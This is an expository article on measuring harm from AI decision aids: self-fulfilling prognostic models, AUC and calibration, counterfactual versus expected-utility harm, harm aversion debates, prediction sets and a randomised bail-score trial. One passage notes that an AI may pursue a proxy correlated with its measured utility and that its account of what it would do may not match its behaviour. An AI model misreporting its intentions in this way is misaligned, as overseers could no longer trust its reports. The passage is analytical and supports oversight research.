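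In the main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then decides to treat only patients with a good forecast, assuming that the side effects are worthwhile for those who will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor forecast, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example it does nothing for slow-growing ones.

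Some invented numbers show what the hospital would see. Suppose the two groups are the same size.

| | Forecast | Survival before, all treated | Survival after, only slow-growing treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months. With the old policy as the reference, this is expected-utility harm to patients with fast-growing tumours, and at least 20% of that group also suffer counterfactual harm.

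A common check on a medical prediction model is its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

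With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the proportion of survivors who had the high forecast and the proportion of those who died who had the low one. Before the hospital adopts the model, these proportions are 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 and 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they are 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and 0.8/(0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67, so the AUC rises to about 0.71, which is an improvement by this measure.

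Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They assume a single yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), a previous policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model is self-fulfilling whenever patients with a high forecast get the treatment and the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either feature group. Whether using the model does harm does not depend on how accurate it was on the old data.

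The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two groups of equal size, whose risks are 40% and 20% without preventive treatment. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 20%. The overall heart attack rate falls from 30% to 20%, but the model's AUC drops from about 0.62 to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

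Under the assumptions above, someone who knows the previous policy and which patients the new one treats can still learn something from the change in AUC.

| Previous policy | Patients treated now | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | those at high risk | harm | benefit |
| Treat everyone | those at high risk | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | those with a good outlook | benefit | harm |
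| Treat everyone | those with a good outlook | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the heart attack example in the first. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects or large differences in how the groups respond. They used no patient data, but they note that doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overly aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

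### Why calibration does not settle it

Checking calibration is a better way to detect the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, which a hospital comparing forecasts with results would notice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that is calibrated on the old data and a new policy that treats some groups and not others. They prove that the model remains calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every group, either the treatment policy is unchanged or the treatment has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed any group's average outcome.

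Calibration can therefore show whether the model changed outcomes, but not reliably whether the change was good. The heart attack model also loses its calibration, because it forecasts a 40% risk for patients whose risk has fallen to 20%.

The usual response to lost calibration is to update the model, but in the radiotherapy example this would remove the only warning that the policy is harmful. A model refitted to the new data would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from those patients, 20% of them would survive, and the forecast would be perfectly calibrated from then on.

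The guarantees of decision calibration do not apply to such a model, because they require correct forecasts under each available action. The hospital's model predicted survival under the old policy, when everyone had radiotherapy, and the hospital used it to decide who should not have radiotherapy. A model that forecast survival with and without radiotherapy would have shown a gain of 0.2 for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones. The hospital could then have halved its use of radiotherapy and kept overall survival at 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models.

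They also recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing survival before and after deployment would reveal the deaths in this example, but in a real hospital other things change at the same time. According to the paper, guidance from American and European medicines regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance, which improved in this example while patients were dying.

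### What an AI's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects

If avoiding harm depends on a causal model, regulators will want to know which model a decision aid is using, but usually they can only observe its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much an outside observer can infer, assuming that an AI behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to a causal model. The paper calls an AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct distribution of outcomes there for every decision. The observer also knows these distributions.

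The paper measures expected harm by a "harm gap". Let d be a decision, d₀ the reference decision, c the context, and Y a utility of 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. The gap is

Ω(d, d₀, c) = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)} | c],

where the average uses the AI's own beliefs. It is the probability, according to the AI, that the person will do badly under d but would have done well under d₀.

If the probability of a good result is p under d and p₀ under d₀, a grounded AI's harm gap must lie between max{0, p₀ − p} and min{p₀, 1 − p}. These are the same bounds that a trial gives.

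The theorem as printed has different limits, max{0, p + p₀ − 1} and min{p, p₀}. These apply to the probability that the person would do well under both decisions, and they cannot be right for the harm gap. For example, a decision compared with itself does no harm, but the printed lower limit is 0.6 when p = p₀ = 0.8.

The corrected range for treatment 2 compared with no treatment is 0 to 0.2. An AI that recommends the drug would therefore make the same recommendations whether it predicted that the drug would kill nobody or one patient in five.

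This range applies only to the environment in which the observer watched the AI. For new environments, the paper bounds the AI's preferences between decisions (the differences in expected utility) but not harm. However, its main example gives enough information to calculate the harm. A medical AI chooses between two drugs, here called A and B, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. The paper gives two causal models the AI might have, which agree about everything in the original environment. The AI then moves to patients who also take another medicine, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had.

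| Environment and model | Success with A | Success with B | Expected harm of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| New, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| New, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An AI with the first model would continue to choose drug B and predict that it would harm nobody. An AI with the second would switch to A, because it would predict that B would harm 60% of patients. An observer could not have told the two AIs apart by their behaviour in the original environment. These harm rates, 0% and 60%, are the lowest and highest that the original data allow. B can't harm more than 60% of patients because the 40% who already had this blood pressure all did well on it.

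The range narrows when the new conditions were already common among the original patients. Suppose 90% of them had the blood pressure in question, and 80% of these did well on B and 50% on A. In the new environment, B must succeed in at least 72% of all patients and A in at most 55%, whatever model the AI has. The observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A, and that it expects B to harm at most 28% of patients relative to A. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range further.

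The paper proves that if the observer knows something about the patients has changed, but not what, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The AI's model could then give either drug any chance of success, from 0% to 100%, so the observer can't infer how much harm the AI expects.

Even the informative limits assume that the AI maximises the utility the observer has measured. If it has learned to pursue something only correlated with that utility, the limits widen. The observer could ask the AI what it would do in the new environment, but according to the paper, its answer may not match its behaviour.

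## Whether harm-averse preferences are coherent

Even if a decision aid had the right causal model and accurate counts of how many patients each treatment would save and kill, treating a death it causes as worse than one it fails to prevent would still need justification. Several statisticians argue that this weighting leads to indefensible choices, such as picking the more dangerous of two guns, or preferring treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A.

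### Two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who must fire one of two guns at himself. The old gun kills him with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7. The agent advising him takes the old gun as the reference and gives twice as much weight to a death caused by switching to the new gun as to a death prevented by switching. If the two guns' results are independent, there are four possible cases.

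| The player | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with either gun | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies with either gun | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies with the old gun only (saved by the switch) | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Dies with the new gun only (killed by the switch) | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. The agent therefore recommends keeping the old gun, although the new one is less likely to kill him. The double weight corresponds to λ = 1 in harm-penalised utility. Any λ above 0.2 leads to the same recommendation, because the switch saves six players for every five it kills.

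The advice also depends on how the results of the two guns are related. Suppose the new game excuses the player with probability 1/7 and otherwise makes him fire the old gun, with the spin it would have had anyway, instead of a separate gun. His chance of dying is 6/7 × 1/6 = 1/7, as before. But the switch now kills nobody and saves one player in 42, so it scores 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84 and the agent recommends it. It would be hard to explain to the player why he should accept one of these games and refuse the other.

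The absurd advice comes from combining harm aversion with the old gun as the reference. If the agent instead compares both guns with not playing, the harm of each gun is its chance of killing him. The old gun then scores 5/6 − λ/6 and the new one 6/7 − λ/7, so the new gun scores higher however harm averse the agent is.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the same numbers can support a sensible decision in another setting. In their example, a judge can release a defendant without payment or set cash bail, which may mean that he stays in jail until his trial. After release, 5/6 of defendants (83%) avoid rearrest before trial. With bail, 6/7 (86%) do. If a defendant's outcome under release is independent of his outcome under bail, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives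 the second group double weight will choose release, and Koch and colleagues think she may reasonably do so, because coercion by the state needs a stronger justification than leaving people alone.

Release may well be the right decision, but a judge can justify it without appealing to the 12%. Bail burdens every defendant who receives it, including the majority whose chances of arrest it does not affect. A judge could subtract a fixed amount of utility for that burden and look only at realised outcomes. She would then choose release whenever that amount exceeded 1/42 of the value of avoiding an arrest. Koch and colleagues themselves mention a utility of this kind. The example shows that a judge can have good reasons to accept a worse average result, but those reasons need not concern what would otherwise have happened to each defendant.

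### Random potential outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil want to keep the extra weight on harm without recommending the old gun. The calculation so far assumes that each player's fate with each gun is fixed, though nobody knows it until he fires. They propose dropping this assumption when the randomness comes from the treatment itself. Each player then has a chance of survival with each gun, so his potential outcomes are random.

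The agent now applies the double weight to changes in that chance. Switching raises it from 5/6 to 6/7 for every player, so there is no loss to count, and the score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. (One line of the paper gives the old gun's survival probability as 1/6, a misprint for 5/6.)

The two calculations have the same steps in a different order. With fixed fates, the agent weights the gain or loss in each possible case and then averages, whereas with random outcomes it averages first and then weights the difference. The order does not affect ordinary expected utility, but it matters when gains and losses have different weights.

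Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the revolvers with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works for everyone except the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. Of 42,000 patients, 7,000 would die with the current antidote and 6,000 with the new one, but 5,000 of those 6,000 would have lived with the current one. Here each patient's genes determine whether she would survive with each antidote, so Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the original calculation, and an agent that gives harm double weight stays with the current antidote.

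They suggest that people might reasonably object to a policy that trades some patients' lives for others', whereas switching guns harms no identifiable person. But if doctors can't test for either condition, nobody can identify the 5,000 patients in advance. Each patient then faces the same odds as the roulette player, a 1/6 chance of death with the old antidote and 1/7 with the new one, and would presumably ask for the new one.

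Another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples makes it harder to separate fixed outcomes from random ones. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could act so that it loses those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed, but Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat it as random because the numbers reflect no relevant difference between people. Similar reasoning seems to apply to an undetectable gene that affects only the response to an antidote. They accept that the right model depends on why someone wants to give harm extra weight, and they see this as an advantage because it makes the modeller state what she considers under control.

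Using no treatment as the reference would settle the snakebite case without that choice. Neither antidote would then harm anyone, since all the patients would have died untreated. A harm-averse agent would therefore recommend the new antidote at any λ.

One of Koch and colleagues' objections to random potential outcomes is that the original scores apply only to life (1) and death (0), and can be extended to chances in between in many ways. If y₀ and y₁ are the player's outcomes with the old and new guns, the formula 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁) also gives the table's scores. Putting in the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7 gives −1/21 again. Gelman and Mikhaeil specify which extension they use, so their result is not ambiguous, but they need a reason for preferring that extension.

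Koch and colleagues also argue that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. If every player has the same two chances of survival, the agent always picks the gun with the higher chance, as it would with ordinary expected utility. They prove a more general version for choices between two options, under mild conditions.

The asymmetry can persist when patients differ, however. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe headache patients, some with migraines that do not respond to the usual drug and others who respond to it with some probability. They give no figures, so suppose the groups are equal in size and a new drug raises the chance of relief from 0 to 30% for migraine patients but lowers it from 80% to 60% for the others. Average relief rises from 40% to 45%. With gains counted half as much as losses, the score for switching is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.025, so the agent keeps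 the old drug. "Harm" here means that one kind of patient has a lower chance of a good result, which is close to expected-utility harm with extra weight for the groups that lose.

### A cycle among three treatments

The tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud shows a different problem, which occurs even if harm and benefit have equal weight. A patient with latent tuberculosis can go untreated, take strong antibiotics or take weak ones. The table shows the share of patients with each outcome and three utility scales that all rank the outcomes in the same order from worst to best.

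| Outcome | Untreated | Strong | Weak | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Infection that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Cured, with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Cured, without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

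Sawant and Stensrud compare the options two at a time by the share of patients who would do better or worse. Strong antibiotics help the half of patients they cure. They also help anyone in the other half who would have died untreated, since even a highly resistant infection is better than death. This second group is between 0 and 1/6 of all patients, depending on the joint distribution, so strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients in total. The same reasoning gives the other ranges.

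| Change | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

At least as many patients gain as lose from every change, whatever the joint distribution. A hospital that adopts any change with this property will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. If each change costs money, the hospital pays for three changes and ends up with its original policy.

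A modest extra weight on harm does not prevent this. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, each of the first two changes benefits 7/12 of patients and harms 5/12. The hospital would then cycle through the options with any weight on losses below 1.4. A weight above 2 rules out the first change under every joint distribution, but then the hospital never treats anyone and one patient in six dies within a year.

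The circle arises because the comparison counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Avoiding death counts as one benefit, and so does being cured without nausea rather than with it. Sawant and Stensrud point out that the circle disappears when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death, because every gain is then the same size.

Expected utility cannot produce a cycle, but the order of the options depends on the scale.

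| Scale | Untreated | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

Scale 2 ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and scale 3 reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud say that, for any order of the three options, some scale consistent with the ranking of outcomes produces it. Expected utility guarantees a consistent answer, but it requires someone to decide first how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one.

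### Menus, contexts and fixed references

Koch and colleagues trace the cycle to how Sawant and Stensrud set up the choice. A comparison is menu-dependent if it depends only on the options on offer at that moment. When the hospital compares strong antibiotics with no treatment, it ignores the weak ones, and it uses a new standard for the next pair, so the results of separate comparisons need not be consistent with each other.

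A comparison is context-dependent if it uses the same list of options even when some are unavailable. For example, one could score each tuberculosis treatment by how many of the other two it beats in the same patient. With independent outcomes, the average score is 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones. Ranking the options by these averages cannot produce a cycle, because each option has a single number.

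The ranking of two treatments can still depend on which other treatments are on the list. If weak antibiotics did not exist, the scores would be 0.42 for no treatment and 0.58 for strong antibiotics, and the order of those two would reverse. A hospital using this method would have to decide whether a drug it cannot obtain should affect its choice between the other options.

Koch and colleagues also restate a result from economic research on regret that limits how far menu-dependent comparisons can be repaired. It covers rules that choose between two options and treat them symmetrically, with neither as the status quo. Such a rule avoids cycles for all possible options and joint distributions only if its choices never depend on what would have happened under the other option. This supports Sawant and Stensrud on pairwise comparisons, although using the fixed list can still avoid cycles.

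The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it uses a fixed reference and measures the size of each loss. The table below applies it to the tuberculosis example, with a scale of 1, independent outcomes and no treatment as the reference.

| Option | Expected utility | Share worse off than untreated | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
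| Strong antibiotics | 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Weak antibiotics leave more patients worse off, but each of them loses less. For any λ above zero, the order is no treatment, weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics. Each option has one number, so again there can be no cycle.

Harm-penalised utility rules out cycles even if the hospital makes each newly adopted treatment the next reference. The hospital switches only if the new treatment's expected utility, minus a penalty that is never negative, exceeds the current treatment's expected utility. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so the hospital can never return to a treatment it has abandoned. It could return to an old drug only under a test that counts patients, like the one Sawant and Stensrud criticise. But the roulette problem remains, because an agent that takes the old gun as its reference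 never cycles but also never moves to the safer gun.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The usual test of whether preferences under risk are coherent comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and stated conditions that modern textbooks give as four axioms:

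- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r.
- Continuity: if she prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.

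A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Firing the new gun gives the player the same odds as a one-in-seven chance of certain survival and a six-in-seven chance of firing the old gun. He prefers certain survival to firing the old gun, so the independence axiom requires him to prefer this mixture, and hence the new gun, to the old one. An agent that sticks with the old gun violates the axiom if the player's survival and death are the only outcomes.

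People also violate independence in this sense. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. Koch and colleagues show that regret about the prize one might have won can explain this pattern.

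They defend harm aversion by enlarging the set of outcomes. In their framework, an outcome includes the action taken, the person's features and what would have happened to her under each action. "Died with the new gun, would have lived with the old one" and "died with the new gun, would also have died with the old one" are then different outcomes. They prove that preferences over lotteries of these richer outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some counterfactual utility function represents those preferences.

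The proof is short because it applies the original theorem to the larger set. This also removes the tuberculosis cycle, but only by treating "strong antibiotics, compared with no treatment" and "strong antibiotics, compared with weak ones" as different things to prefer. A critic can reply that detailed enough descriptions make almost any strange pattern of choice consistent. The hospital that changes its standard three times still pays for each change, however its options are described.

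Koch and colleagues use the enlarged set to identify the axiom at the centre of the disagreement, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Adding it turns counterfactual utility back into standard utility. If a doctor gives the same drug to the same kind of patient, with the same distribution of results, the axiom requires her to be indifferent to any difference in what would have happened otherwise. Treatment 2, for example, cures 80% of patients whether the allergy is independent of robustness or occurs only in those who would have died anyway. A doctor who accepts the axiom is indifferent between these two versions, while a harm-averse doctor prefers the second.

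A weaker axiom lets preferences depend on what would have happened under each action separately, but not on the joint distribution of outcomes across actions. It leads to the additive utilities that trial data can identify.

Gelman and Mikhaeil are therefore right that harm aversion can conflict with the axioms when the only outcomes are life and death, and Koch and colleagues are right that it need not be self-contradictory. Neither result settles the original question of whether a death the doctor causes is worse than one she fails to prevent, so neither shows whether she should care about the difference between the two versions of treatment 2.

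Koch and colleagues also use independence to argue against random potential outcomes. In their example, everyone in one population dies with the old treatment and lives with the new one, while the reverse is true in a second population. The new treatment scores 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. In a mixture of 40% from the first and 60% from the second, survival is 60% with the old treatment and 40% with the new one, so the new treatment again scores 0. Independence requires it to score higher in the mixture than in the second population alone.

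This objection depends on how the score is divided between the two treatments. Gelman and Mikhaeil define only a single score for switching, which is −1 in the second population and −0.2 in the mixture. The mixture is therefore better by this measure, as the axiom requires.

### Counterfactuals without determinism

The roulette calculation assumes that it makes sense to ask whether a player who died with the new gun would have lived with the old one. Judea Pearl, whose framework underlies most formal work on counterfactuals, answers such questions by adding hidden variables until the model determines every outcome. Dawid objects that these variables may not correspond to anything real. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid on this point but still thinks the questions have answers.

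A simplified version of his argument involves a wheel that stops at one of three positions and lights a red, green or blue lamp. Suppose the position is all there is to know about the wheel and fully determines the colour, but a model records only whether the wheel stopped at red. If it did not, the lamp could be green or blue. Making the model deterministic would require a separate variable that determines which of the two it is. But that variable would also need a value when the wheel stops at red, and in that case there is nothing left for it to describe. A model can therefore be irreducibly random even when the world it describes is deterministic.

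For such cases, Beckers keeps the model's probabilities and treats the potential outcomes as independent. This means that, once the model includes every real cause, the outcome of the actual action is no evidence of what would have happened under another. The method gives a single answer where Pearl's approach generally gives a range. For the two revolvers, based on the chances of death alone, the share of players killed by the switch could be anywhere from 0 to 1/7. If only a random spin influences each result, Beckers's method gives 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42.

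The same figure produced the score of −1/21, so giving up determinism alone does not stop a harm-averse agent from choosing the old gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid that choice only because they also average each player's chances before weighing gains against losses.

Beckers restricts the method to models that include every cause of every outcome. He thinks people can meet this condition for systems they have built, such as AI systems and other computer programs. Doctors can rarely meet it for patients. Assuming independence gives the wrong figure for treatment 1, for example, because a model with only the recovery rates omits the traits that determine who recovers.

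He also describes the independence assumption as a formal device, since only the potential outcome for the action taken corresponds to anything real. The 5/42 is therefore a weak reason to refuse the new gun. It reflects no trait of the player and nothing about the guns except their chances of killing him, and the new gun is less likely to do so.

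## Measuring harm when a person decides with an AI's advice

The agent in the roulette example tells the player which gun to fire, and he obeys. Most decision aids have less control, because a doctor or judge sees the advice and then decides. The natural reference is the same person deciding without the aid. On the counterfactual view, the aid does harm in a case if that person would have decided correctly alone but decides wrongly with the aid.

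This is different from lowering the person's average accuracy. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans.

| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong alone | 12 | 8 |

She is right about 80 scans alone and 88 with the aid. If all mistakes are equally bad, the aid does no expected-utility harm, because her accuracy rises by eight points. But it does counterfactual harm in four cases. An aid that corrected eight mistakes and introduced none would produce the same two accuracy rates.

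### Aids that narrow the choice

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines decision aids whose design can cause this kind of harm. The aid shows an expert a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and she has to choose one. A classifier gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. The set contains the answer with the highest score and any other answer that scores at least 1 − t, where the designer chooses the threshold t. At t = 0 the set normally contains one answer, so the classifier decides, while at t = 1 it contains every answer, so the expert decides alone.

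Experts must choose from the set so that the result doesn't depend on how well they judge when to trust it. Earlier work showed that people forced to choose from such sets can be more accurate than either they or the classifier would be alone. But when the set leaves out the correct label, the restriction prevents experts who would have chosen that label from doing so.

Richens and colleagues start from what happened with the aid and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from the expert's unaided answer and ask what she would have answered with the aid. They prefer this version because it lets them estimate harm before anyone deploys the aid. Averaged over all cases, both versions give the same result, which is the share of cases in which the expert would be right alone but wrong with the aid.

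Estimating that share from unaided answers requires an assumption about how people use the sets. Straitouri and colleagues consider two, both based on the idea that fewer options make a choice easier.

- Counterfactual monotonicity: if an expert would pick the true label from a larger set, she would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- Interventional monotonicity: for cases of the same kind, experts pick the true label from the smaller set at least as often as from the larger one.

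The first assumption is about the same person facing the same case twice, so no experiment can confirm it. The second compares success rates, which an experiment can measure.

Under the first assumption, an aid does harm only when the expert would have been right without it and the set of labels it offers leaves out the true one. Suppose the sets leave out the true label in eight cases out of 100, and the expert would have got two of those eight right without the aid. The harm is then 2%.

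The second assumption gives only a range for the harm, from 2% to 19%. In the other 92 cases, the expert alone is right in 75 and wrong in 17. With the sets she does at least as well on average, so she makes at most 17 mistakes there, and all of them could be in cases she would have got right alone.

### Keeping harm below a limit

Suppose a hospital wants the aid to do harm in at most a share α of cases. Under the first assumption, it needs n past cases with known answers and the experts' unaided predictions. For each threshold t, it counts the cases, k, in which the expert was right and the set would have left out the true label. It then picks the smallest t for which

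(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 past cases, k can be at most 9 for a limit of 5% and at most 1 for a limit of 1%. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold can meet a limit of 1%. Any larger t also qualifies, because larger sets leave out fewer true labels. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples of past cases and over new cases, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold that results in harm above the limit.

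A version of the method for the second assumption keeps the upper end of the range below the limit, but it is much less useful. The upper end includes every case in which the expert is wrong without the aid and the set contains the true label, and those are the only cases the aid could correct. A 5% limit on harm therefore also stops the aid from correcting more than about 5% of cases. In the example, the method could not approve even a set with every label, which does no harm by definition, because the upper end would be 23%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

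They tested the first version on 32,431 predictions by 145 people, who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories without help. They used five classifiers and simulated how people would choose from the sets. On the most distorted photographs they kept, the simulated people working alone were right 77% of the time, and the classifiers were right between 69% and 85% of the time. A second dataset contained 194,407 predictions by 2,751 people who had actually used such sets, built with the best of the five classifiers.

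Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. The thresholds the method accepted usually kept harm within the limit, but it often rejected others that would also have done so. When the limit was 1%, the most accurate aids exceeded it.

The first of these findings is the most secure because it requires no assumption about how people use the sets. Anyone who has to choose from a set without the true label will be wrong. Showing that total harm stays below the limit does require assuming counterfactual monotonicity, even with the second dataset, because that dataset doesn't record what the same person would have answered both with and without the set.

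The choice of definition changes the recommendation. A designer who considered only expected utility and treated all mistakes as equally bad would pick the most accurate threshold, but the 1% limit on counterfactual harm rules it out. Straitouri and colleagues also count all mistakes equally, which they name as a limitation. Leaving a melanoma out of the set can do far more harm than confusing two kinds of harmless mole. They tested the method only on distorted photographs, so the size of the trade-off in medicine is unknown.

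### Letting the person answer first

Later work has the person answer before the AI does. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the human and the AI build the prediction set together, and these sets outperformed those that either produced alone. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the person proposes a set of labels and the AI revises it to satisfy two requirements. If the proposal contains the true label, the AI should rarely remove it, which limits counterfactual harm. If the proposal lacks the true label, the AI should often add it. Among the sets that meet both requirements, the AI looks for the smallest on average, since a set with every label would meet both but be useless.

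This arrangement makes harm much easier to measure because the person's proposal is on record. Once the true label is known, anyone can count how often the AI removed a correct proposal, without relying on the monotonicity assumptions. But the count covers only the sets, and a doctor can still pick the wrong label from a set that contains the right one. It also assumes that the doctor would have reached the same answer alone, although she might think less carefully if she knows that the AI will revise it.

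It is harder to tell which answer is the reference when the person and the AI go back and forth. By the second round, the doctor's proposal already reflects the AI's first reply. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration* points out that a designer can't calibrate the system on stored data, because people's behaviour changes in response to the system. Users of its method define for themselves what counts as harm over the whole exchange, and their definition has to specify which answer is the reference. If the AI talks a doctor out of the right diagnosis in the first round, comparing the final set with her first proposal would reveal harm that a comparison with her latest proposal would miss.

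### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The aid is the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can choose either.

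The judge saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and its main outcome is new criminal activity, which occurred in 25% of cases. Arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

A decision counts as correct if the judge releases someone who would not commit a new crime after release, or sets cash bail for someone who would. But nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As a result, they can count the mistake of releasing someone who then commits a new crime, but not the mistake of setting cash bail unnecessarily.

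Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its level. In an invented example, each group contains 1,000 people.

| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Judge with the score | 570 | 130 | 300 |

The number of people who would commit no crime after release should be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. If the judge releases ten more of them with the score, she must be setting bail for ten fewer. Unnecessary bail therefore falls by ten, whether from 190 to 180 or from 250 to 240. The other kind of mistake also falls by ten, so the score prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If Δ means the value with the score minus the value without it, the general rule is

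Δ(unnecessary bail) = −Δ(released, no new crime).

The journal version of 2025 prints this step without the minus sign, but the theorem that follows has the correct sign.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. They found the same when they looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people. They describe the estimates as relatively precise.

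They also asked how the score would do if it replaced the judge. No judge followed it automatically, so the data give only a range for the difference. Even so, the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail. On these data, the judge does better if one case of unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. For lower weights, the data do not show which is better. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge, but it is too old to indicate how current models would perform.

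These results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not a final assessment of the score. But the lack of improvement fits other evidence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in the courts and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

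### What no change on average can hide

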